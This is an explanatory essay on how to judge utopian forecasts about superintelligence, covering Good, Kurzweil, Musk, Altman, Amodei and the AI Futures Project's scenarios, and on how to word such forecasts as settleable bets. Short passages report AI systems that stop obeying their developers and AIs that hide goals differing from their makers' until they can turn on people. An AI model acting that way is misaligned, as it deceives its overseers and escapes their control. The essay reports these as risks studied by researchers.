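# Immortality, abundance and the end of work: how to judge the utopian forecasts attached to superintelligence

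## The popular story and the people who tell it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Since the 1960s a line of mathematicians, inventors and company founders has predicted that people will build it, and many of them attach a promise. Soon after it arrives, they expect, most goods will cost next to nothing, people will no longer need to work for pay, and medicine will halt or reverse ageing. Most people meet these utopian forecasts in news reports, podcasts and blog posts, where they usually come as a single story. The story has parts, though, and a reader can accept one part while doubting another. In order, the steps are these:

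1. Developers build human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI: AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, about as well and as cheaply. Definitions vary from one forecaster to the next.
2. That AI takes over the research that improves AI, so progress speeds up and keeps speeding up. The usual name for this is an intelligence explosion.
3. The explosion produces superintelligence.
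4. Superintelligent systems set off a burst of science and industry. In the boldest versions the whole economy grows by about 30% a year or more, which economists call explosive growth. At that rate it doubles in under three years.
5. Abundance follows: most goods and services cost so little that ordinary people can have nearly all they want of them.
6. Paid work ends, because machines do the jobs and people live on what the machines produce.
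7. Medicine defeats ageing. The usual marker is longevity escape velocity, the point at which remaining life expectancy rises by at least one year per calendar year.

Steps 1 to 3 each lead to the next step, and step 4 leads separately to each of the last three. The happy ending is therefore three forecasts, and some could come true without the others. Doctors could defeat ageing in a country where everyone still had a job, and machines could end paid work without making most people rich, if the machines' owners kept the proceeds.

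### Where the story came from

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism for the popular story. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and then turned to a theory of how brains work. People remember a short passage that the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) later quoted at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In it, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to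 tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century.

Good's machine is more intelligent than any human from the start. Most later versions of the story start the explosion with a machine that only equals human researchers, so they need a further reason why it would outpace those researchers.

Vernor Vinge gave the story its name, the singularity, and a predicted date. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching some "essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge applied the word to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he described as "a point where our models must be discarded". He based his timing largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if the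 event came before 2005 or after 2030. Before it happened, he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs, until it caused the true technological unemployment that had long been predicted. He counted human extinction among the possible results. He also described how the singularity might never happen. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and no machine would ever "wake up".

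The promised rewards came mostly from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of scanners and speech-recognition systems who has written about thinking machines since 1989. He makes the case in the opening chapter of his best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near*, published by The Kurzweil Library as *The Six Epochs* (2005). Kurzweil argues from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which the rate of technical change doubles every decade, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. If the first decade holds 20 years' worth of progress, the next 40, the next 80 and so on, ten decades add up to 20,460 years. Half of that total falls in the final decade, so the figure depends almost entirely on the doubling never slowing down.

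Kurzweil used that curve to predict most of the benefits that people now attach to superintelligence. Machines would rewrite their own designs in ever faster cycles. Molecule-sized manufacturing devices, which he expected in the 2020s, would make almost any product from cheap raw materials. Nanobots, robots measured in millionths of a metre, would reverse ageing inside the body, so that people could "live as long as we want", which he distinguished from living forever. He expected computers to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, so this forecast can soon be checked. He also quotes Good's famous passage but stops just before the condition about docility. His latest book has a similar tone. Nautilus, a science magazine, quotes his prediction that in the 2030s a standard of living "considered luxurious today" will be relatively inexpensive, and that the singularity will arrive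 some time in the 2040s.

Urban (2015) then told the story on his blog in *The AI Revolution*, two long illustrated essays. The first appeared on 22 January of that year. Ryan, who posted a link to them on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that readers had shared the first 22,000 times by the time the second came out. He expected the pair to become the standard popular introduction for some years. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans.

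Tim Urban combined these ideas into one story with two possible outcomes. In the second essay, published on his site Wait But Why in 2015, he borrowed the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of humanity walking along a balance beam. In this picture, superintelligence will probably knock humanity off, into either extinction or lasting safety from extinction. The good outcome he described included an end to climate change, cancer and hunger, and an "age refresher" that a 60-year-old could enter and leave with the body of a 30-year-old. Urban expected so much because he took superintelligence to mean more than a human mind running faster. A chimpanzee's brain running thousands of times faster would still not learn to use a set of tools to build an intricate model, and Vinge had earlier made the same argument about a dog. Urban asked readers to imagine a machine as far above them as they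 are above the chimpanzee.

Urban also estimated when superintelligence would arrive. He reported a 2013 survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked hundreds of AI experts when human-level AI would exist. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The median respondent then gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, and 75% within thirty. The survey had no figure for when that chance would reach 50%, so Urban guessed twenty years, added them to 2040 and got 2060. He rightly called these statistics speculative, since the twenty years were a guess and adding two medians does not generally give the median of the total.

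None of these writers quite explains how anyone can forecast life after the singularity. Urban states flatly that nobody can know what a superintelligence will do, yet a few pages later he describes its clinics. If the singularity is the point at which models fail, nobody has a model that predicts abundance after it. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to offer. Kurzweil replied that human powers of abstraction are good enough to make meaningful statements about life afterwards. He may be right, but he is only asserting confidence, and he would need more than that to put a date on cheap luxury.

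### The current versions

On 29 September 2026 Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, spoke to reporters outside the West Wing with President Donald Trump beside him. He said that an "age of abundance" was by far the most likely outcome of advanced AI, and that people would have a "universal high income" (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*). With robots and superintelligence, he said, everyone in the world could have better medical care "than anyone here, including me". When a reporter called out that people without a job would not get it, Musk answered that jobs have always changed, and recalled the buildings full of human "computers" who once worked out bank interest by hand (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*).

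The phrase "universal high income" plays on universal basic income, a regular cash payment that gives everyone a minimum income. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, explains that Musk's version would instead give everyone a high standard of living, because AI and robots would produce enough goods and services to support it. Musk used the phrase as early as 2023, in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. Kanchwala notes that Musk did not explain at the time how it differed from universal basic income.

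Musk's remarks on work are hard to reconcile. At the White House he predicted that jobs would evolve, and cited steady unemployment figures and strong demand for workers. Almost three months earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Backs Chamath's Bold AI Thesis* (2026), he had agreed with the investor Chamath Palihapitiya that AI and robots would make work optional. Novak's *Elon Musk* (2026) lists several of his promises that Americans will not have to work at all and that nobody will need money. The statements are compatible if he means that jobs will change now and become optional later, which is roughly how Hilotin reads him. But they predict opposite things about employment, so anyone who wants to hold Musk to a forecast needs to know which one he means and for what year.

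The vocabulary changed on the same day. *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had decided to rename AI "super intelligence". He signed the new name into policy, which is why Musk corrected himself mid-sentence from "AI" to "SI". An American official who speaks of super intelligence may now mean an ordinary chatbot.

Other company heads tell the story with different emphases. Axios' *Shield your eyes* collects several of the industry's manifestos, the longest of them by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote on 23 September 2024 that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)", though it might take longer. That phrase could mean March 2030 (two thousand days) or September 2035 (four thousand). He promised "massive prosperity" and expected that fixing the climate, founding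 a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace.

Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published his version on 30 July 2025. He accepted that AI may one day produce abundance, but thought it would matter more that everyone had "a personal superintelligence" to help them reach their own goals. In Musk's version, people benefit through a shared income instead.

In June 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, saw a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years. Hassabis told *Wired* that if AGI came, there should be "an era of maximum human flourishing" in which people would begin to colonise the galaxy in 2030. Since 2030 was also the earliest date in his range for AGI itself, his forecast left almost no time between the two.

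None of these four statements includes a promise to end ageing. That part of the story comes from Kurzweil and Urban. A headline that technology leaders foresee the end of both work and death usually combines several people's predictions.

All four men also run companies that build AI. Axios suspects that an industry that needs hundreds of billions of dollars in new investment may have no choice but to promise paradise. This is a good reason to discount the men's confidence but a poor reason to call the forecast false, since Good and Vinge made the central argument decades earlier with no AI company to finance.

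### The people who judge such claims

Several groups try to put numbers or structure on the story. One group is superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Researchers measure this accuracy by comparing the probabilities a forecaster gave on many questions with what happened. For example, about 70% of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should occur. Nobody has built up such a record on questions that take thirty years to settle, so trusting superforecasters on superintelligence partly means extrapolating from their short-range record.

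Expert surveys, such as Müller and Bostrom's, ask people who know the technology, but the answers depend a good deal on who takes part. When the author James Barrat polled participants at an annual AGI conference, 42% expected AGI by 2030 and only 2% answered "never", as Urban reported. Most people who attend such a conference already believe AGI is possible. Knowing how to build AI is also a different skill from predicting how hospitals or a whole economy will use it.

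Crowd forecasting sites let the public post probabilities and combine them into a single figure that changes as news comes in. The most useful feature of these sites is that their questions, unlike White House remarks, come with resolution criteria, which specify what counts as a forecast coming true, by when and on whose data.

Scenario writers tell the future as a dated narrative. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes AI models that supervise the development of newer models until the newer models stop following their developers' instructions. It has two endings, one in which a race between the United States and China leads to human extinction and another in which caution prevails and people reach an abundant future. Writing in such detail forces a writer to explain how each step leads to the next, and readers can see where the explanation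 is weak. But every added detail also makes the whole story less probable, even though it usually makes the story more convincing.

Economists start from output, wages and the tasks workers do. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimates that AI will lift the economy by only about 1% by 2035, a figure Kanchwala contrasts with Musk's. Growth of 30% a year would make the economy almost fourteen times larger in ten years. A gap that large probably means the two sides have different machines in mind. Some experts outside economics share the more modest view and regard AI as a "normal" technology like the personal computer and the smartphone, which changed a great deal but left most of life as it was.

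### What makes a forecast speculative

Good put the word "speculations" in his title. A forecast can be speculative, without being false or impossible, because it has no base rate, which is a count of how often similar things have happened. To judge whether a new cancer drug will pass its trials, people can look up how many earlier drugs did. There are no earlier cases to show how soon superintelligence will follow human-level AI, so people fall back on analogies such as Vinge's, the rise of humankind among the animals.

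A forecast can also lack an agreed test. Two people could look at the same economy in 2045 and disagree about whether abundance had arrived, because neither had said beforehand how cheap things must be, or for whom. Forecasts of AGI have the same problem, and now forecasts of superintelligence do too. A carelessly worded bet on whether the US government will use superintelligence by 2030 could pay out solely because of Trump's renaming.

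A forecast may also depend on an earlier step that nobody has yet shown to be achievable. Hassabis's forecast of flourishing is conditional, meaning that it predicts what will happen if another event happens first. Someone can think that event unlikely and still be nearly certain of what would follow it, but this distinction is often missing from reports. Urban was surprised to find that most of the experts who disagreed with Kurzweil thought everything he predicted could happen if humanity got safely to superintelligence, but that getting there was the hard part.

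The three weaknesses don't always occur together. Longevity escape velocity has a fairly clear test, because statisticians already publish tables of remaining life expectancy, but in the popular story it depends on a burst of medical science that only superintelligence can supply. Abundance may not need the earlier steps, since Vinge thought the world might get "a glut of technical riches" even without superhuman machines, but nobody has agreed on how to recognise it.

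## Find which steps are argued and which are assumed

A forecast that runs through seven steps needs a reason for each, and few writers supply all seven. A reader can find the gaps by going through the text with the list of steps, copying out the writer's reason under each one, and marking the step as argued, asserted or silent. A step is argued if the writer gives a reason that somebody could check or dispute, asserted if the writer only states that it will happen, and silent if the writer never mentions it. A step with a bad argument still counts as argued, because the aim at this stage is only to find out what there is to test.

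In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else". His reason is that ideas and energy have long been the fundamental limits on human progress. The step to abundance therefore counts as argued, though only in a sentence and with no evidence. Any summary of the claim should include its conditions, because "theoretically" weakens it considerably and the three words in brackets cover the whole question of who would get the goods.

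Some writers openly assume a step for the sake of discussion. That is more honest than asserting it, but it gives a reader no more reason to believe it.

### A century of medicine in ten years

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explains his reasoning more fully than most. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what the world might look like with powerful AI "if everything goes right". By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for weeks. It would have no body, but it could operate laboratory equipment and direct people. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, and he calls them collectively a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

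That definition presupposes step 1 and includes most of step 3. Amodei thought such AI could come as early as 2026, but he set aside the question of timing to write about the five to ten years after it arrives. He therefore assumes steps 1 and 3, and tells the reader so. Many biologists have objected that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. He replies that powerful AI will be a virtual biologist who designs and runs the experiments. This reply follows from his definition, so anyone who doubts that AI will soon run a laboratory well is disputing that assumption.

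Amodei deals with the intelligence explosion in a footnote. He writes that AI will probably help to build better AI, but with less effect than people might imagine, because extra intelligence helps less and less once other things run short. This is an argument about step 4, because slow clinical trials would limit how fast a smarter AI could cure diseases but would not stop the AI from becoming smarter.

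He names five things that could run short or get in the way:

- Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so an enormous increase in computing power makes forecasts reach only slightly further ahead.
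- People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for drug trials.
- Physical laws limit such things as how many transistors fit on a chip.

Amodei expects intelligence to eventually find ways around most of these limits, though not around physics. He uses the list to reject two views, that superintelligence would transform the world within days and that it would add very little. The list shows where delays will occur but not how long they will last, so he must base his figure for the speed of progress on something else.

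It comes from his account of how biology advances. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks that a lot more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Successful projects often start small, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them at the same time.

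At ten times the speed, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He strongly doubts that a hundred years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments must wait for others. He does not expect clinical trials to prevent the tenfold speedup. Most trials are slow because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked well and were approved in nine months.

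Researchers who make several big discoveries tend to have the best laboratories and the most money, so their success may not be due to skill alone. But Amodei's figure depends most on how quickly the work that follows a discovery gets done. Suppose the big discoveries account for half of progress, and AI speeds up only those, by a factor of ten. If the other half continues in parallel at its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast, and ten years produce 55 years of progress at the old rate. If each discovery has to wait for follow-up work that now takes half the total time, overall progress is only about 1.8 times as fast, and ten years produce about 18. Amodei holds that nearly everything else in medicine follows from the big discoveries. He may well be right, but his figure is correct only if the rest also follows quickly.

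The forecast of a doubled lifespan has weaker support. Amodei notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling, to 150, would be "on trend". But the same figures also fit a gain of 35 years per century of progress, which would raise life expectancy to only 110. In a footnote he concedes that slowing ageing differs from curing disease, and he relies on smooth trends tending to continue even when their causes change. He adds that drugs have lengthened the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but not that human lifespan can be extended to match. He is more careful about escape velocity, which he says people "may" reach once they live to 150, with no guarantee that biology allows it.

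Amodei becomes less confident when he turns to economies. For poor countries he describes a "dream scenario" of 20% growth a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. From his starting figure of $2,000, ten years at that rate gives about $12,400, close to China's level, but five years gives about $5,000. He calls the scenario something to aim for and says it will not happen by default, so it should not count as a forecast. On paid work, he argues that people will keep their jobs for a while after powerful AI arrives, because they will do whatever part of each job AI still does badly. He then asserts that in the long run AI will become too capable and too cheap for that to last.

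Apart from the hopes it expresses, Amodei's essay makes a conditional forecast that biology could advance about ten times as fast if powerful AI arrives and does what people want. Reporting that Amodei predicts lives of 150 years leaves out both conditions.

In 2024, Amodei suggested an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources to people based on what the systems judged worth rewarding, using values ultimately derived from human ones. In late November 2026, he denied that he or Anthropic supports handing control of humanity's future to AI, according to *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026). Williams thinks Amodei's writing reasonably implies the opposite. If the denial is sincere, it presumably rules out any version of that economy in which people could not overrule the AI systems, but it does not affect the argument about biology.

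### Reasoning from a curve

Unlike Amodei, who looks at one science, Kurzweil (2001) looks at the whole history of technology. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* begins with positive feedback, in which each stage of evolution produces better methods that bring about the next stage sooner. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he expects it to accelerate too. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, which makes the growth rate itself grow. Each method eventually reaches its limits, and then another replaces it.

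Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computers. He plotted how much calculating speed $1,000 would buy across 49 machines from throughout the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Over that period engineers moved from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, but told readers not to bet on computing slowing down then.

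Kurzweil thus supports his claim that computing gets cheaper with real data, but he then extends the pattern to technology as a whole, which has no agreed unit of measurement. His evidence for this is a list of milestones from the first cells to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between them. The gaps may shrink partly because whoever draws up such a list chooses what to include, and people remember recent inventions best. The fact that computing has gone through five successive methods also doesn't show that a sixth must exist.

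*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account that shares its title with Amodei's essay, describes the law as a trend that is supposed to prove the singularity inevitable. But an exponential curve never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil agrees that the curve has no mathematical break. His singularity is the stretch of the curve where change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. To get there from cheap computing, he asks what a thousand scientists would invent if each were a thousand times more intelligent than today's and worked a thousand times faster. He answers that they would invent ways to become even more intelligent. That is probably right, but the question assumes that superintelligent scientists exist. To draw conclusions about wages or ageing, he must also assume that the economy and the human body will improve as steadily as computers did, because the law alone implies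 nothing about either.

Altman uses the same curve to reassure people that living through the singularity will feel manageable. Exponential progress, he writes, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". His singularity "happens bit by bit", whereas Kurzweil used the word for a rupture in human history. A headline such as Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) will therefore mislead a reader who has Kurzweil's meaning in mind.

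Altman's case for faster progress rests on loops, in which AI helps to build better AI and robots help to build more robots. As evidence, he reports that scientists already say they are two or three times as productive with AI. He calls this only a "larval version" of self-improvement, because AI does not yet rewrite its own code unaided. The case then depends mostly on two conditional claims. Progress will be very different if AI allows people to do a decade's research in a year or a month, or if the first million humanoid robots can run the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories. Both claims are surely true, but neither is a reason to expect its condition to be met.

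Altman forecasts only one price, that of intelligence, which he says should fall to nearly the cost of electricity once machines build the data centres. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about a two-hundredth of a cent. This is a good argument that answers will be cheap, but not that houses will be, because a house also needs land, materials and a building permit.

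Altman argues against the popular forecast that work will end. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he points to the industrial revolution as evidence that people will find new things to do. He also says that people care what other people think and do, but care very little about machines. He thinks a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would see many of today's jobs as fake, and he hopes the jobs of the far future will look just as fake to us. He doesn't mention an end to ageing.

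### Abundance before superintelligence

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that works out the later steps year by year. Its subtitle is "Plan A" because the team means it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

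Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the plan alongside an interview with its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. In the plan, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, doubling roughly every thirteen and a half months. Governments cap growth at one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for computing power. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend passes the proceeds on to everyone else. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* puts that dividend at $1 million per person by 2035. It also quotes the scenario's figure of 60 million AI workers in 2033, running continuously at 20 times human speed, which gives them as much thinking time as 1.2 billion people who never slept.

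The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even if it does happen, the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15%. Together these figures imply about a 4–17% chance that the plan goes ahead and avoids catastrophe.

The order of events matters more than the figures. The AI in the scenario outperforms top human experts and costs less than they do, and the number of AIs doubles once or twice a year. Governments hold its capabilities at that level in the mid-2030s. Explosive growth, abundance and the end of most paid work therefore arrive years before superintelligence, with no intelligence explosion. Amodei's compressed century doesn't need an explosion either. A reader who rejects steps 2 and 3 of the popular story still has to address the later steps, because some forecasters reach them without those two.

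A narrative can make 85% growth seem natural without giving a reason for it, and this one would read just as smoothly with 20%. The reasons are in the accompanying material. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* counts more than a dozen supplements that explain in detail how the plan would work. The growth figures come from the project's own economic model, so anyone who disputes them should start there. According to a footnote to the scenario, which a reader quotes beneath AI Futures Project's announcement, the model has world output rising about 200-fold over the 2030s, which works out at about 70% a year. The footnote infers that the average person's real wealth rises by the same factor, because the population hardly grows and because of the dividend. For an ordinary person, that holds only if governments pass on the gains in full.

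Rodriguez and Cox also argue that governments could enforce such a deal. They report that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare to one another, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new one. Few utopian texts contain any argument about enforcement.

The table gives the marks for all four texts. The column for Kurzweil covers only the law of accelerating returns as an argument.

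| Step | Amodei | Kurzweil | Altman | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level AI | Openly assumed | Argued, from the price of computing | Asserted | Argued, from recent trends |
| 2. Intelligence explosion | Self-improvement asserted; argued to have limited effects | Argued, from feedback | Argued for an early form; the rest is an "if" | Possible, but a treaty prevents it |
| 3. Superintelligence | Openly assumed, in the definition | Asserted, in a thought experiment | Asserted | Delayed until 2040 |
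| 4. Burst of science and industry | Argued, for biology | Argued, from past trends | Two "ifs" | Argued, in an economic model |
| 5. Abundance | A goal | Needs a further premise | Argued for the price of AI; one sentence on the rest | Argued, from cheap machine labour |
| 6. End of paid work | Argued against for the near term; asserted for the long run | Needs a further premise | Argued against | Argued, from cheap machine labour |
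| 7. End of ageing | Argued, from a trend | Needs a further premise | Silent | Not one of the plan's aims |

### Premises that are easy to miss

A forecast may depend on premises that a list of its steps leaves out. One way to find them is to suppose that one step has happened but the next has not, and ask why. In 2050, for example, an AI might have designed a drug that reverses ageing, but the public cannot get it. The AI's owners may have kept the drug for themselves, regulators may have refused it, or the trial may have another twenty years to run. The AI may also have stopped following instructions before anyone could make the drug. The forecast needs a premise that rules out each of these.

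The most important assumption is that AI will do what people want, which researchers call alignment. Good included it in his 1965 definition of the last invention, but later writers often leave it out. Amodei makes it a condition of his whole essay. Altman says it must be solved first, before superintelligence is made cheap and widely available, but he gives no reason to expect success. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Altman of trying to convince people that everything will be fine when, in Mowshowitz's view, it will not be by default.

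Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the most detailed account of abundance, would probably agree with that criticism. Asked whether people will solve alignment, he told Rodriguez and Cox that "no, we are not going to solve these problems in time". He worries most about hidden failures, since an AI that knew its aims differed from its makers' could conceal this until it no longer needed to. Under present conditions, he thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people. He therefore expects the premise that alignment will be solved to fail unless governments change course.

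Forecasters also tend to assume that people will share the gains. Altman says a much richer world could seriously consider policies it could never afford before, which is true but doesn't mean it would adopt them. Amodei is fairly optimistic that new treatments will reach most people, because markets lower prices, as they did for mobile phones, and because voters will demand access. He guesses about half the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. But inequality of wealth seems harder to him, and he offers no solution that he trusts.

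Governments have to cooperate as well. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but were held back by regulation or misplaced fear. Plan A requires even more of governments, which must restrain AI research while letting robots rebuild the economy. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that Plan A assumes that by 2028 political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of a race with China. The reader also objects that the plan never considers whether Washington might use its legal powers to take over the AI companies.

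Finally, factories, laboratories and people have to keep pace. Amodei treats this as the central question, while Altman relies on robots to solve it. Kokotajlo expects goods to become cheap quickly but society to change more slowly, because people will still think at their ordinary speed even with AI advisers that think a hundred times faster.

### Utopia as a goal

Some defenders reply that these visions were never forecasts. Stephen Cave, academic director of a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, makes a version of this case in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute. He argues that averting apocalypse is not enough, and that if AGI is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. He draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century to propose a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope". Amodei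 similarly writes that fear alone will not motivate people. Kokotajlo has a more practical use in mind, according to Astral Codex Ten. He wants Plan A to serve as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining scheme, voters can ask where it leads and whether that is as good as Plan A.

This defence answers one common objection. A goal does not have to be probable, so Plan A's estimated 5–20% chance is no reason to stop working towards it. But a goal can justify an action only if the action makes the goal more likely, and whether it does is a factual question. Someone who wants companies to build superintelligence faster because it could cure ageing needs to estimate how likely it is to do so and how likely it is to kill people first. Those estimates are forecasts, and they need the same kind of support as any other. Musk cannot use this defence,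 because he told reporters that abundance was by far the most likely outcome.

A goal must also be something that people want. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, which found that they do not see Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as desirable. One poll in one country cannot settle whether people want these futures, and answers depend heavily on how the pollster describes them. Still, the result counts more against a goal than against a forecast, because a forecast can come true whether people like it or not. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, suggests that one reason for the dislike is that even the optimistic visions leave people little room to decide their own future. Cave proposes that people should choose which transformations they want, so a utopia that most of them reject would fail by his standard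 too.

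## Write the promise as a question that can be settled

Once a reader knows which steps a forecast assumes, the next task is to word it so that people who disagree now will have to agree later about who was right. Good resolution criteria include an event, a threshold for how much of it counts, a date, a data source and a rule for unclear cases. The forecast "AI will bring abundance" includes only the event.

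In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three other people made a bet that has all five parts. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) makes MacAskill's side the winner if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. The data come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a US government statistics office. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it should expect a profit only if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

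Much of the fine print keeps either side from winning for the wrong reason. Measuring from the peak prevents a rebound after a deep recession from counting. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will rely on the Bureau's third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions will not reopen the bet. A neutral arbiter will settle any dispute, though the parties have not yet chosen one.

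The 15% threshold is half the rate that economists call explosive, so MacAskill could win his bet without the boldest growth forecast coming true. In a question on the crowd forecasting site Metaculus, the user nostramus quotes a higher threshold from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who reserves the term "transformative AI" for software that could speed up world growth tenfold, to 20–30% a year.

### Three promises rewritten

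Musk's "universal high income" sounds like a government payment, but in his version cheap goods do much of the work. A fair test should therefore measure what households have, whichever law or market gave it to them:

> In any year up to 2040, will a US household poorer than 90% of the others have at least four times the resources it needs to stay out of poverty?

The US Census Bureau publishes suitable data, and Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* already uses a measure of this kind. It compares a family's resources, including benefits and after taxes, medical costs and childcare, with a poverty threshold. A rule for unclear cases could keep that threshold at its 2026 level, adjusted for inflation, and count free services at the price the household would otherwise pay.

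Nobody seems to have forecast that exact question, but people have forecast related ones. In November 2025, Metaculus listed two of them beside an older question by casens (2021). Forecasters gave a 5% chance that the US, the UK, China or any EU country would enact a universal basic income before 2030. They gave a 25% chance that a G7 country would run a public pilot for at least 25,000 people before 2031, though neither event would give anyone a high income.

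Even a careful threshold can leave room for argument. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will any country implement an UBI (universal basic income) before 2040?* stood at 63%. The payment must cover an average person's basic living costs, and traders were already discussing whether the Marshall Islands had met that test. One doubted that $800 was enough. Another Manifold question, *Which UBI policy will be adopted after mass unemployment due to AI?*, separates payments at the level of the minimum wage, the median income and a "utopian" income. Traders gave these 23%, 54% and 17%, and gave 71% to no basic income at all. These figures add up to 165%, although only one of the four outcomes can happen first.

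"Work will be optional" could mean that people can afford not to work or that most of them don't. A question about jobs alone would count mass unemployment as a success, so it needs a condition about income:

> In any year up to 2040, will fewer than 30% of Americans aged 16 or over have a job while at least 90% of households have at least twice the resources they need to stay out of poverty?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of people with jobs, which was about 60% in 2025. The question is still flawed, because the answer would be "no" if everyone could stop working but most people chose to carry on. If "optional" is meant literally, the question should drop the part about jobs and raise the income threshold.

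In October 2025 Metaculus (2024) showed a 1% chance that the employment share would fall below 30% before 2030, and an 8% chance that it would fall below 51.3%, the low point of the COVID pandemic, in some month of 2030. When Metaculus asked what the share would be five years after AGI, the median answer in the second half of 2026 was 39.7%, with a 25% chance that it would be below 17.7% and a 75% chance that it would be below 55.6%. The probability that work becomes optional therefore depends on how low employment must fall before work counts as optional, and adding the condition about income cannot raise that probability.

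The promise to cure ageing needs a measure that a handful of rich patients cannot satisfy:

> Before 2050, will remaining life expectancy at age 65 in any country of at least five million people rise five years or more above its previous peak within five years?

The Human Mortality Database, an academic collection of national records, could supply the figures. As in the growth bet, the peak matters because a country recovering from a war or an epidemic can gain life expectancy quickly without new medicine.

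Forecasts vary with the threshold. In October 2025, Metaculus' *By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend* (2020) gave a 58% chance of an average gain of at least 25 years. The same page showed a 17% chance that an approved treatment would reverse people's biological age by ten years before 2032. In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will any country have a life expectancy at birth* (2019) gave 2060 as the median date for a country to reach a life expectancy of 100, with a 31% chance that this would happen after 2075.

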